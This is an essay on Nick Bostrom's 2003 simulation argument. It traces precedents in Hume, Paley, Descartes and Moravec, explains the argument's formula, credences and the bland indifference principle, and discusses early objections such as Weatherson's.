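# Bostrom's simulation argument and why it gets a better hearing than theistic claims about purpose

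## Designed worlds and claims about purpose before 2001

In the simulation argument, published in 2003, Nick Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization reaches technological maturity, almost none that does runs simulations of people like its ancestors, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis is only the last of these, that we live in a computer simulation. As Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, a person can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis.

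If the simulation hypothesis is true, our world has an intelligent maker, as theists also believe. Their maker is an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Many readers without religious belief dismiss that God yet take seriously the possibility of a simulator, whoever built and runs the simulation. Bostrom tells of a lifelong atheist who called the simulation argument the best argument for God's existence he had ever heard and immediately became agnostic. One man's reaction is weak evidence of how others respond, but it is odd because most of the ideas that moved him have a long history in philosophy.

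### The design argument

Theists usually claim that God made the world, and human beings in it, for a purpose. Accounts of that purpose differ, though Christian and Muslim writers have often said it is to worship or know God. Believers may base their claim that the world has a purpose on scripture or religious experience. The support that most resembles a case for simulators is the design argument, because it starts from observation of the world and infers a mind behind it. Philosophers also call it the teleological argument, from *telos*, the Greek word for a goal or purpose.

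The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the design argument a classic statement in order to attack it. In his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779, available at Hume Texts Online), a character named Cleanthes compares the world to one great machine that contains countless smaller machines. Their parts fit one another, and means fit ends, as they do in the things people build. Cleanthes reasons that like effects have like causes, so nature's maker has a mind somewhat like ours, with much greater abilities.

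William Paley, an English clergyman, wrote the best-known version of the design argument in 1802. He argued that someone who finds a watch on the ground sees that its parts work together for a purpose and infers a watchmaker, which nobody would do on finding a stone. Paley thought the eye was as good a proof of a maker as the telescope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, his reasoning does not have to depend on a likeness between eyes and watches and can rest on two premises: some things in nature bear the marks of intention, and such marks cannot arise without a mind.

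Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection took away most of the support for the claim that only a mind could produce organs that look designed. Unplanned variations, which the environment keeps or eliminates, can yield such organs. Defenders of design often answer that God set up the laws under which evolution produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this move with a rich uncle who dies in suspicious circumstances. His relatives accuse the niece who stands to inherit of poisoning him. When investigators find that he died from a mix-up among his medicines, the relatives suppose that she switched the bottles. They may be right, but the finding gives them no new evidence against her. Since the late twentieth century, defenders have put more weight on fine-tuning, the apparent fitness of the physical constants for life.

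Even if a design argument showed that a mind made the eye for seeing, it would not establish what people are for. Showing that the mind is God's would take a separate step.

### Hume's imperfect makers

Hume criticises that step. Philo, the sceptic of the *Dialogues*, begins by doubting the comparison with machines. We infer a builder from a house because we have seen builders put up houses, but nobody has watched a universe being built. Philo also argues that thought, which he calls a "little agitation of the brain", is only one of many causes at work in nature, and he sees no reason to take it as the model for the whole.

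He makes a stronger objection when he grants Cleanthes the comparison and asks what follows. If we judge causes by their effects, we should ascribe to a cause only what the effect requires, so a finite world is no evidence of an infinite maker. Nor is it evidence of a perfect one, because we have only this world to look at and can no more grade it than a peasant who had heard no poem except the *Aeneid* could rank that poem among others. Even if the world is splendid, its maker may not be. A dull carpenter can build a splendid ship by copying a design that others improved through ages of trial and error, and a world-maker may likewise have "botched and bungled" many worlds before this one. And since many people join to build a ship or a city, several gods may have joined to build a world.

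Cleanthes could object that one maker is a simpler supposition than several. Philo answers with a pair of scales. When one pan rises, we know that an equal weight lies in the other, even if we cannot see it, but we cannot tell whether that weight is a single mass or a heap. If it far exceeds any single body we have ever met, a heap is the better guess. Philo then lists possible makers: an infant deity who abandoned its first attempt out of shame, an inferior deity whose superiors laugh at the result, and a senile deity that has since died and left the world to run on alone.

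Hume's imperfect makers resemble Bostrom's simulators. In *An Argument for Humean Creationism*, Everett (2010) argues that fallible beings much like us, with better computers, very probably made our world as a simulation. Everett credits Hume with proposing imperfect makers as a reasonable alternative to Christian creationism. This overstates Hume's support for the idea, since Philo lists such makers to embarrass Cleanthes and adds that he cannot see why so wild a theology is better than none.

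Of the other two speakers, Cleanthes is unworried by the catalogue, because every item on it still includes a designer, and he thinks that is a sufficient foundation for religion. Demea, the orthodox believer, is appalled. He asks how we could trust or worship our makers if we cannot tell whether they are one or many, perfect or imperfect, alive or dead. He thinks a religion that leaves this open is useless in life. Cleanthes has a point about the existence of a maker, but the claim about purpose needs the knowledge of the maker that Demea finds lacking, since a maker's intentions matter to believers largely because of who the maker is.

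Not all philosophers have accepted Philo's rule that a cause should be no greater than its effect requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Newton as a counterexample. He concluded from a few observations in a tiny part of the cosmos that all matter attracts all other matter, and the simplicity of this claim counted in its favour. A theist can likewise argue that one unlimited God is a simpler hypothesis than several limited ones. This is a reasonable answer to Philo, but it relies more on a judgment about simplicity than on the evidence of design, because observation alone cannot distinguish God from Philo's apprentices.

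### Descartes' demon

The idea that our whole world might be someone else's contrivance also has a sceptical precedent. In *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes (1641) set out to discard every belief he could find any reason to doubt, to see what remained. His senses had sometimes misled him. He had often dreamt that he was sitting by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he knew of no sure way to tell waking from sleep. An all-powerful God could even make him go wrong each time he added two and three. Since God is supposed to be good, Descartes instead imagined a malignant demon, powerful and cunning, who produces the sky, the earth and all external things as illusions.

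Descartes did not think that the demon was likely. In the same pages he calls his ordinary opinions "still highly probable" and says it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them. He adopted the demon as an exercise to counteract habit, because he wanted certainty and the mere possibility of error rules that out. He comes close to a probability claim in his reply to readers who would rather deny God than doubt everything. He tells them that the less powerful the cause of their existence, the more probable it is that they are imperfect enough to be always deceived. But this is a worry about the reliability of human faculties, and it does not make the demon more likely.

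Bostrom insists that his argument differs from such scenarios. He assumes that the world is roughly as we take it to be, adds premises about what future technology could do, and asks what we should then believe. If simulated people were a tiny fraction of all people, he says, we could not be quite certain that we were not simulated, but nobody should care.

A story by Everett shows how a sceptical fantasy can turn into a reasonable belief. You wake in a room with 99 vats, each holding a brain wired to a monitor. Your job is to watch over them, and you remember nothing else. The monitors show that a device on your head is sending your experiences to the brains, so that each brain also seems to itself to be a person walking about a room full of vats. One hundred minds now have the same experience, and at most one of them is the attendant. You should therefore put the chance that you are a brain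 in a vat at 99 per cent or more. The monitors let you compare the number of deceived minds with the number of undeceived ones. Descartes provides no such numbers, and without them the possibility of deception has no particular weight.

### Moravec's count

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied this kind of counting to the real world years before Bostrom published. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicted that intelligent machines would spread through space and turn the matter they occupied into computers. He estimated that storing a human mind would take 10¹⁵ bits, and storing a person with a body and immediate surroundings would take 10¹⁸. A city of a million people would then need 10²⁴ bits. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the 10⁵⁶ atoms of the solar system would hold 10³⁰ such cities. For the visible universe he arrived at 10⁵¹ cities. His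 own figures multiply to 10⁵², but the error does not affect his argument.

Moravec thought minds of that size would have about as little interest in us as we have in bacteria. But people occasionally think about particular bacteria, and a vast mind might occasionally recall a human event. If it recalled the event in enough detail, it would recreate the people involved, with their bodies, thoughts and feelings, and they would be as alive there as anywhere. Even if such minds spent a minute share of their effort on this, they would replay all of human history many times over, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic changes. He concluded that the present moment "almost certainly is" one of these replays, and most likely one that never happened physically.

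He made the same argument more bluntly in an interview that Platt (1995) wrote up for *Wired* in *Superhumanism*. He said that robots will re-create us any number of times, while the original world exists at most once, so "statistically speaking" we probably live in a copy. He added that since we cannot get out, we might as well pretend that it is real.

Moravec, like the vat attendant, reasons from many copies to "probably a copy", but on much weaker evidence, since the attendant can see the vats and Moravec has only a forecast. The forecast assumes that a mind can run on a computer, that machines will fill space, and that they will bother to remember us. He defends the last assumption with little more than the remark that it would take only a tiny effort. Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, later argued that if we do not think we are now in a simulation, we are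 not entitled to believe that our descendants will run a great many simulations of their forebears. A reader can accept this and still doubt the forecast.

Moravec later moved away from his 1992 argument, which relied on counting simulations of the past. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) starts with Descartes' demon and observes that virtual reality will soon give engineers the demon's powers. It describes a simulated person in a closed program, who might work out the program's rules by patient experiment but never discover the computer. Moravec then argues that, under a suitable interpretation, anything, even a rock, counts as a simulation of any possible world, and that every possible world is equally real to its inhabitants. If he is right, the number of computers replaying the past does not determine how many minds like ours there are, which would undermine his 1992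 argument.

### Credence, prior probability and Bayes' rule

Words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" express degrees of belief. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and give it a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two norms that most Bayesians accept. Credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case should add up to 1. When new evidence comes in, a person should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility it rules out and scale up the rest in proportion. A claim's credence before the evidence arrives is its prior probability, or prior.

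Bayes' rule gives the result of the scaling. A medical example comes from a study of how doctors interpret test results, *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*. One per cent of the women who take a mammogram have breast cancer. The test comes out positive for 90 per cent of the women who have the disease and for 9 per cent of those who do not. A woman who gets a positive result should then set her credence that she has cancer at

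(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. Counting heads makes this easier to follow. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women test positive too, so only 9 of the 98 or so positive results come from women with the disease. The prior matters a great deal here. If 10 per cent of the women had cancer, the same test with the same result would justify a credence of about 53 per cent.

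The prevalence of breast cancer provides a prior for interpreting a mammogram, but no such rate exists for universes with makers. Bayesians disagree about how to choose a prior in such cases. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is consistent with a person's other credences. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be unbiased, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. This rule has long been controversial. Two people may therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and reach very different conclusions.

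The design argument also requires an estimate of how probable it is that a designer, if there were one, would make eyes like ours. The philosopher Elliott Sober, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that without very specific assumptions about the designer this probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Benjamin Jantzen answers that the rival hypothesis of chance is just as vague until someone specifies it. Philo's catalogue is an early form of Sober's objection, since an infant deity and a perfect one would presumably make different worlds. The demon hypothesis is specific enough to avoid this objection, because a demon bent on giving Descartes exactly the experiences he has would make those experiences certain. But ordinary experience is just what we should expect without a demon too, so it does nothing to raise a low prior.

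### Two senses of "respectable"

Calling a claim "respectable" can mean that people discuss it and give it a credence well above zero, or that it deserves this treatment. The word is best kept for the first meaning, which is where simulators and God differ. Whether audiences are right to treat them differently depends on the reasons for each claim, and they could be taking simulators too seriously or God not seriously enough.

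The simulation idea was not respectable at first. Moravec set out the counting argument in 1992, and *Wired* printed his conclusion three years later. Bostrom recalls that for a couple of years he tried a rough version of his own on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences. They would agree that it was kind of interesting and then change the subject. One evening, on the way to the gym at Yale, he saw how to make it rigorous, and the paper he wrote from it drew wide attention from scientists and philosophers. How far his colleagues had misjudged the idea depends on how much the rigorous form added.

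## Bostrom's argument as published in 2003

Bostrom's paper circulated as a draft for a couple of years before *The Philosophical Quarterly*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it in April 2003. The printed title is *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, although Oxford's online record lists it as *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. In thirteen pages, Bostrom goes from a premise about minds, through estimates of future computing power, to a short calculation and a rule for judging which observer one is. He asks why we should suppose that we are not in a simulation if our descendants will probably run many simulations of people like us.

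### A premise about minds

The argument concerns us only if simulated people have experiences, because otherwise none of us could be one of them. Bostrom therefore starts with substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on something other than a brain, such as a computer. In *The Simulation Argument*, a newspaper article from May 2003, Bostrom explains that on this view you are conscious because your brain carries out a certain kind of computation, not because it is made of squishy biological matter.

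The argument needs only a weak form of this view. Bostrom has to assume that suitable programs would in fact be conscious, not that this is necessarily true. He assumes that copying the structure of a human brain's computations in fine detail, for example down to individual synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another, would be enough to produce consciousness. He does not have to assume that a conscious program would behave like a human being in every situation, or pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse so well that a judge takes it for a person.

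Brains also depend on chemicals that act on a smaller scale than a synapse, such as neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors. Bostrom accepts that these matter to thought and learning, but he assumes that they affect experience only through their effect on the brain's computations. If any difference in experience requires a difference in when synapses discharge, then a simulation at the level of synapses would capture everything the simulated person could feel.

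Bostrom gives no argument for the premise that computers could be conscious. He says that others have argued for it and that its weak form is quite widely accepted, though not beyond controversy. If computers cannot be conscious, a point philosophers still dispute, then mature civilizations might be common and might run billions of simulations of their ancestors, and we would still not be in one. All three of his propositions would then be false, so his conclusion that at least one is true depends on the premise.

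### How much a mature civilization could compute

Bostrom next asks how many minds a posthuman civilization could simulate. Such a civilization has most of the technology that physical law and available resources permit. He sets no date for reaching this stage and says the argument works equally well if it is hundreds of thousands of years away. He calls this part of the paper philosophically unnecessary. His later calculation is valid for any number of simulations, but its result is surprising only if the number could be enormous.

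Bostrom looks for a lower bound on future computing power, because new physics might allow faster computers and an upper limit is therefore hard to defend. It is fairly safe to base a lower bound on mechanisms that engineers already understand. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second, not counting its cooling and power supply. Robert Bradbury had estimated roughly 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Bradbury's figure comes from an unpublished manuscript, and nobody has built anything like either machine. His estimate is still cautious compared with that of the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that physical law would allow a one-kilogram computer as many as 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bostrom uses Bradbury's estimate because it is enough for his argument.

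Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. Moravec took the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, which researchers already understood and had reproduced in silicon, and scaled its computing requirements up to the whole brain. This gave about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Bostrom's own earlier estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, was 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Simulating the inner workings of each synapse could take more. But much of the brain's fine structure probably serves as backup for noisy and unreliable parts, and better processors would not need it. Memory is no tighter a constraint than speed, and simulating the senses adds almost nothing, because they deliver at most about 10⁸ bits a second.

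The calculation depends on how much of the world a simulator has to compute besides the brains. Simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless physicists discover something radically new. Bostrom argues that a simulation only has to be good enough that the people in it notice nothing wrong. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant galaxies in compressed form, since we can observe only a few of their properties from Earth and our spacecraft. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, a popular essay prompted by the *Matrix* films, gives the example of the book in the reader's hands. The simulation has to include its look, weight and texture, but not its atoms unless someone puts a page under a powerful microscope.

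Computers are an exception, because we build them so that vast numbers of unobserved tiny events produce results we can check independently. Bostrom concludes that simulators might have to keep track of every logic element in every computer on Earth. In 2003 he thought this was no obstacle, since all human computing power was negligible by posthuman standards, but he added that simulating our machines might one day take more computing power than simulating our brains.

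If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom adds a comparison with computer games, which draw only what a player can see and often generate the landscape as the player moves through it. Since the simulated brains are part of the program, simulators could read them and prepare a scene before anyone turned to look at it. He also points out that our brains, without any technology, produce dreams that convince us while they last.

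The comparison with dreams makes it plausible that a mind is easy to fool, but it is weaker evidence that little computing power would be needed to fool a whole community of scientists who compare their measurements over centuries. For that, Bostrom relies on the great intelligence he ascribes to the simulators. He does not estimate the computing power needed to invent consistent detail on demand, and his estimate for a simulated history covers only the brains.

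### The cost of an ancestor-simulation

An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of a people like us, detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious. Bostrom works out its cost in a footnote. He assumes that 100 billion people have lived, for 50 years each on average, and that a year has 30 million seconds. Those three numbers multiply to 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. The cost of simulating them all is then

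1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations, if a brain needs 10¹⁴ a second

1.5 × 10²⁰ × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, if a brain needs 10¹⁷ a second

The printed range is 10³³ to 10³⁶, so Bostrom's own inputs give about fifteen times as much as he reports.

The slip affects one sentence of the paper. Bostrom says that one planet-sized computer, devoting less than a millionth of its capacity to the task, would need only a second to simulate everything that human beings have ever thought and felt. A millionth of the 10⁴² operations it performs in a second is 10³⁶, the top of his published range. With the corrected figure, the simulation could take up to fifteen seconds at that fraction of the computer's power.

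This makes no difference to the argument. Bostrom says that an estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and a factor of fifteen is little more than one order of magnitude. Even at the higher figure, a planet-sized computer using a millionth of its power could finish about two million ancestor-simulations in a year. In *Why Make a Matrix?* Bostrom suggests that a civilization might eventually build millions of these computers. His conclusion that a posthuman civilization could run a huge number of ancestor-simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources holds unless simulating a history takes many millions of times more computation than he supposed.

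### The fraction of people who are simulated

Bostrom then asks what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations. He calls this fraction f_sim and builds it from the following quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our technological level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that have at least some members with the interest and the resources to run a significant number.
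- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

Imagine a large number of civilizations at our level, C of them. They contain C × H original people. Of these civilizations, f_P × C become posthuman, and f_I of those run N_I simulations each, so there are f_P × f_I × N_I × C simulated histories. If each history has H people in it, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

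f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I × C × H) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × C × H + C × H)

Dividing top and bottom by C × H leaves the formula on which the paper depends:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated histories for every original one. The 2003 argument assumes that simulated and original histories have the same average population, a flaw that Bostrom and a co-author repaired in 2011.

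Suppose that one civilization in ten at our level matures, so f_P = 0.1, and that one in a hundred of the mature ones runs ancestor-simulations, so f_I = 0.01. If each of these runs 1,000 simulations, the product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1. There is then one simulated history for each original one, and f_sim = 0.5. If each runs 1,000,000, the product is 1,000 and f_sim = 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. One planet-sized computer could run more than a million simulations in a year with a millionth of its power.

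Since N_I could be so large, f_sim will be close to 1 unless something else in the product is very small, and the only candidates are f_P and f_I. Therefore at least one of three propositions must be true:

1. f_P ≈ 0: almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman.
2. f_I ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1: almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

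N_I determines how close to zero the fractions must be. If N_I is two million, the yearly output of that one computer, the simulated share of people is 1 per cent or less only if no more than about one civilization in 200 million both matures and runs simulations. If one in ten matures, no more than about one in 20 million of the mature ones may run them.

The propositions can also overlap, which is why Bostrom says "at least one". If only one posthuman civilization in a million ran simulations, most people would agree that almost none did. But if each of those civilizations ran a trillion simulations, simulated people would still vastly outnumber unsimulated people.

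In an infinite universe with infinitely many simulated and original people, the fraction f_sim would have no definite value. The 2003 paper leaves this case aside, but in the FAQ Bostrom proposes using densities instead of totals. His measure uses a sphere in base-level reality, the world that is not itself simulated, centered on the computer running our simulation. As the sphere grows, the fraction of human-type experiences inside it that are simulated approaches a value, which replaces f_sim. He adds that cosmologists need such a measure anyway, because in a large enough universe someone makes every possible observation, so theories can be tested only by which observations are typical.

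### From the fraction to a credence

So far the argument concerns populations. Bostrom still has to connect f_sim with what you should believe about yourself, and he does so with the bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing tells you which kind you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Bostrom writes this as

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

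where SIM is the hypothesis that you are in a simulation and the upright line means "on the supposition that". If f_sim is close to 1, your credence that you are simulated should therefore be close to 1 as well.

The principle is easiest to accept when all the minds concerned have the same experiences, like the attendant and the 99 brains in Everett's vat room. Simulated and original people would have different lives and memories, as any two people do. Bostrom maintains that the principle still applies as long as we know of no difference in experience that goes with being simulated. To illustrate this, he supposes that x per cent of the population has a certain genetic sequence in their "junk" DNA, the part of the genome once thought to do nothing. The sequence has no visible effect, and nobody knows of any trait that goes with it. Unless you have had your DNA tested, your credence that you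 have the sequence should be x per cent, even though the people who have it differ from you and from one another.

The example is persuasive because, by stipulation, the sequence has no known link with anything a person can observe. A critic could accept the principle but resist applying it to simulations by arguing that we do have relevant evidence, for instance that simulated lives would tend to be unlike ours. Bostrom holds that we have no information that would let us predict such a difference.

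One of Bostrom's two shorter arguments for the principle is about betting. If everybody had to bet on whether they were in a simulation, and everybody knew that almost all people were, those who followed the principle would bet that they were, and almost all of them would win. Bostrom makes this argument only on the condition that betting odds are some guide to rational belief. It also counts a simulated person's win the same as an original person's.

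Bostrom also supports the principle with a sequence of possible worlds in which the simulated share of people rises from 98 per cent to 99, 99.9 and 99.9999. At 100 per cent you could deduce that you were simulated. Someone whose credence stayed low throughout would have to jump to certainty at the last step, and it is more plausible that credence should rise gradually towards certainty. The sequence gives little guidance about a world in which half of all people are simulated, but the argument needs the principle mainly for worlds in which almost everybody is, where the sequence supports it best.

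Bostrom grants in the FAQ that we may be an early generation, living before any simulated people exist, but he asks how probable this is. Simulated people would also have the impression that nobody had built an ancestor-simulation yet. If everybody with such experiences guessed that they belonged to an early, original generation, almost everybody would be wrong.

The bland indifference principle is much narrower than the rule, mentioned earlier, of spreading credence evenly over possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. That wider rule can contradict itself. If you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, you could spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, which gives a probability of one half that a cube's side is 1 centimetre or less. You could also spread it evenly over the possible volumes, which run up to 8 cubic centimetres, and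 the probability would then be one eighth. Philosophers call puzzles of this type Bertrand's paradox, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Bostrom avoids them because his principle applies only once the share of simulated people is given and the question left is whether you are one of them. It does not apply to rival hypotheses about what the world is like.

It also differs from the premise of the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had defended in the same journal. In that argument, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far. If there will be 200 billion in all, being born around the 100 billionth is not unusual. If there will be 200 trillion, a random person would have only about one chance in two thousand of being born so early. So your place in the order of births counts as evidence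 that humanity will end fairly soon.

Many people find the doomsday argument's conclusion absurd, and some might blame the bland indifference principle for it. Bostrom replies that the argument needs a much stronger and more controversial premise, namely that we should reason as if we were random members of the whole human race, past, present and future, even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. The bland indifference principle applies only where we have no information about which group we belong to, so a person can consistently accept it and reject the doomsday argument.

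### What each proposition would mean

Bostrom argues that if almost no civilization at our level becomes posthuman, humankind will almost certainly fail to do so too, because he sees no reason to think our species is specially protected. Particular evidence could change this. If we found that a giant asteroid was about to hit us, for example, we should conclude that we had been unluckier than most and that our chance of failure was higher than the general rate. At present, Bostrom thinks we have no reason to consider ourselves special in either direction.

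Humanity might fail to reach a posthuman stage yet survive for a long time at or somewhat above its present level before dying out, or technological civilization might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. But Bostrom finds it most natural to imagine that every advanced civilization develops some powerful technology that then destroys it. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which might allow someone to build tiny machines that feed on organic matter and copy themselves until nothing else is left alive.

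The claim that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor-simulations requires what Bostrom calls a "strong convergence" among advanced civilizations. Virtually every posthuman civilization must either have no members with both the wish and the means to run large numbers of simulations, or have laws that reliably stop them. A lack of interest among most governments or most citizens would not be enough.

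This could happen if all advanced civilizations concluded that it is wrong to create simulated people who suffer. Bostrom doubts that creating them is obviously wrong, since we tend to regard the existence of the human race as good. Even if all these civilizations agreed, they would need a social order that could enforce the ban everywhere. Alternatively, posthumans might lose the desire to run such simulations. They might be so intelligent that they had nothing to learn from replaying their history, and they might find recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure when they could stimulate their brains' reward centres directly.

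Many humans would run ancestor-simulations if they had the means, but this is limited evidence about posthumans, and Bostrom concedes that they may regard many of our desires as silly. His more secure point is that posthumans would have to be very uniform for almost none of them to run such simulations. On *The Simulation Argument*, the website where he collects the debate, he considers a paper which concludes that civilizations would refrain from simulations for fear that their own simulators would shut them down. He answers that most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilizations valued simulations more than safety, or if a few of their members occasionally ran some against the common interest. If posthuman societies do all converge on not running simulations, they must be very unlike any society we know, with no relatively wealthy, independent individuals who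 have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

If almost everybody like us is simulated, then the simulation hypothesis, that we ourselves are simulated, is almost certainly true. In that case, the universe we observe would be a small piece of what exists, and the physics of the world containing the computer might or might not resemble ours. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis would change our daily lives very little, because ordinary study of the world we see would remain our best guide to how the simulators had set it up. He also draws a loose comparison between simulators and gods.

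The hypothesis allows for several levels of simulation. Programmers already run simulated computers, known as virtual machines, inside real ones and inside one another. A simulated civilization could likewise become posthuman and run ancestor-simulations of its own, so our simulators might be simulated too. The simulators at the bottom level would have to supply the computing power for every level, and Bostrom suspects that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much of it. If so, we should expect them to end our simulation when we are about to become posthuman.

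The paper also discusses simulations in which only one person is conscious and everyone else is simulated in just enough detail to be convincing. An ancestor-simulation holds about 100 billion people, so one-person simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as common as ancestor-simulations for most simulated people to live in them. Bostrom is not sure that such unconscious people are possible, since perhaps nothing can behave exactly like a human being without being conscious.

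Our own future could help us choose among the three propositions. If we one day ran ancestor-simulations, we would have strong evidence that civilizations survive and want to run them, and we would have to conclude that we were simulated. Bostrom ends the paper by saying that unless we are in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation, which also counts against forecasts like Moravec's.

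It is also unclear which proposition we should hope for. Bostrom first suggests that we may hope to be simulated, since that would make it less likely that civilizations like ours perish before they mature. But if simulators tend to end simulations before the inhabitants become posthuman, our best hope is that mature civilizations lose interest in running them.

### Bostrom's own credence

The formula does not favour any of the propositions. In his conclusion, Bostrom says that in our present ignorance it seems sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" among them. Someone who did so would have a credence of about one third that almost everyone like us is simulated and, by the bland indifference principle, the same credence that they are simulated themselves.

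The even division does not follow from the bland indifference principle. That principle concerns which observer you are, and Bostrom says it does not require us to be indifferent between hypotheses about the world whenever we lack evidence. The one-third figure is a judgment about which futures are likely, and he gives it less support than any earlier step of the argument.

Bostrom later gave a lower number. In 2005 he wrote that a credence of "something like 20%" seemed quite reasonable, and that one might well think the probability was below one half. He gave the same figure in Tierney's *New York Times* column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch* (2007), describing it as only a gut feeling. By 2025 he had stopped offering a number, partly because it could suggest false precision. In the FAQ he assigns the hypothesis only a "substantial probability" and says that we have no very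 strong evidence for or against any of the three propositions.

This position is easily confused with the claim that we are simulated. Tierney wrote that, given one "pretty reasonable" assumption of Bostrom's, it was "almost a mathematical certainty" that we are in a simulation. The assumption was that civilization survives to build the necessary computers and then runs many simulations, which amounts to denying the first two propositions. Tierney thought this likely, and put the odds that we are simulated above 20 per cent and perhaps above one half.

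Bostrom reports that people who accept the argument often say it is obvious which of the three propositions is true, but disagree about which one. He thinks many, if not all, of them are overconfident. In his view, if we found a hazard that destroys practically every civilization before it reaches technological maturity, the two propositions that don't involve extinction would become less likely. If we came close to maturity with no such danger in sight, both would become more likely.

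### Why Bostrom does not regard it as scepticism

Bostrom denies that giving substantial credence to living in a computer returns us to Descartes' demon, because he begins from the world as we take it to be rather than from doubt. In *Why Make a Matrix?* he similarly argues that the modern version of the demon story, in which a mad scientist feeds false signals to a brain in a vat, gives you no positive reason to think you are that brain.

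Bostrom's starting beliefs include what we appear to know from science about how fast matter can compute and how much computing a brain does. Unlike a sceptic, he relies on these ordinary factual claims, which he needs to show that there could be so many simulated people.

Sceptics want us to be less sure of what we thought we knew, whereas Bostrom wants us to be more confident in a definite claim about the world, that at least one of his three propositions is true. Accepting this claim affects much of what people ordinarily expect of the future. Someone who thinks that humanity will probably flourish for millions of years, that its descendants will be curious and rich, and that we are certainly not simulated has to give up at least one of these beliefs, even though the argument doesn't cast doubt on any of them by supposing that a demon deceives us.

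## Early objections and the correction of 2011

Critics soon asked whether Bostrom could get from ordinary beliefs about the world to a substantial credence that we are simulated. *Are You a Sim?* (Weatherson 2003), one of the first criticisms, appeared in the same volume of *The Philosophical Quarterly* as Bostrom's paper. Weatherson assumed that simulated people could be conscious and thought it unlikely that extinction, technical barriers or lack of interest would stop our descendants from creating huge numbers of them. He expected simulated people to far outnumber unsimulated people, but still held that we may be confident that we are not simulated. Bostrom remarks on his website that Weatherson thereby accepts the third of the three propositions, which Bostrom does not.

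### Four readings of the indifference principle

Weatherson criticizes the bland indifference principle, by which your credence that you are simulated should match the share of people like you who are. Because Bostrom had defended it with the example of a sequence in junk DNA, Weatherson infers that he must be relying on a more general principle, that if a fraction x of people like you have any given property, your credence that you have it should be x. He looks for a reading of this general principle that is both true and strong enough to support Bostrom's argument, testing each candidate on Rat, an imaginary woman who is perfectly rational but otherwise much like us.

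On the first reading, the principle applies to every property and governs what Rat believes now. Read this way, it is plainly false, as Bostrom agrees, because Rat may know that few people enjoy spaghetti westerns and still be quite sure that she does.

The second reading covers only properties that Rat does not know whether she has. Weatherson refutes it with an invented property. In his example, Rat stubbed her toe last night while drinking beer, watching baseball, listening to bootleg recordings and thinking about the simulation argument. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are either an unsimulated person who has had an experience like this or a simulated person who has not. Since almost nobody has had one, the sumans are almost exactly the simulated people. If more than 90 per cent of people are simulated, well over 85 per cent are sumans.

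Rat does not know whether she is simulated, so she does not know whether she is a suman either. Under the second reading, her credence should be above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman. But nobody who has had the experience can be both. Her credence that she is both must be at least 0.9 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.75, so she would have to be at least 75 per cent sure that she never had an experience she remembers from last night.

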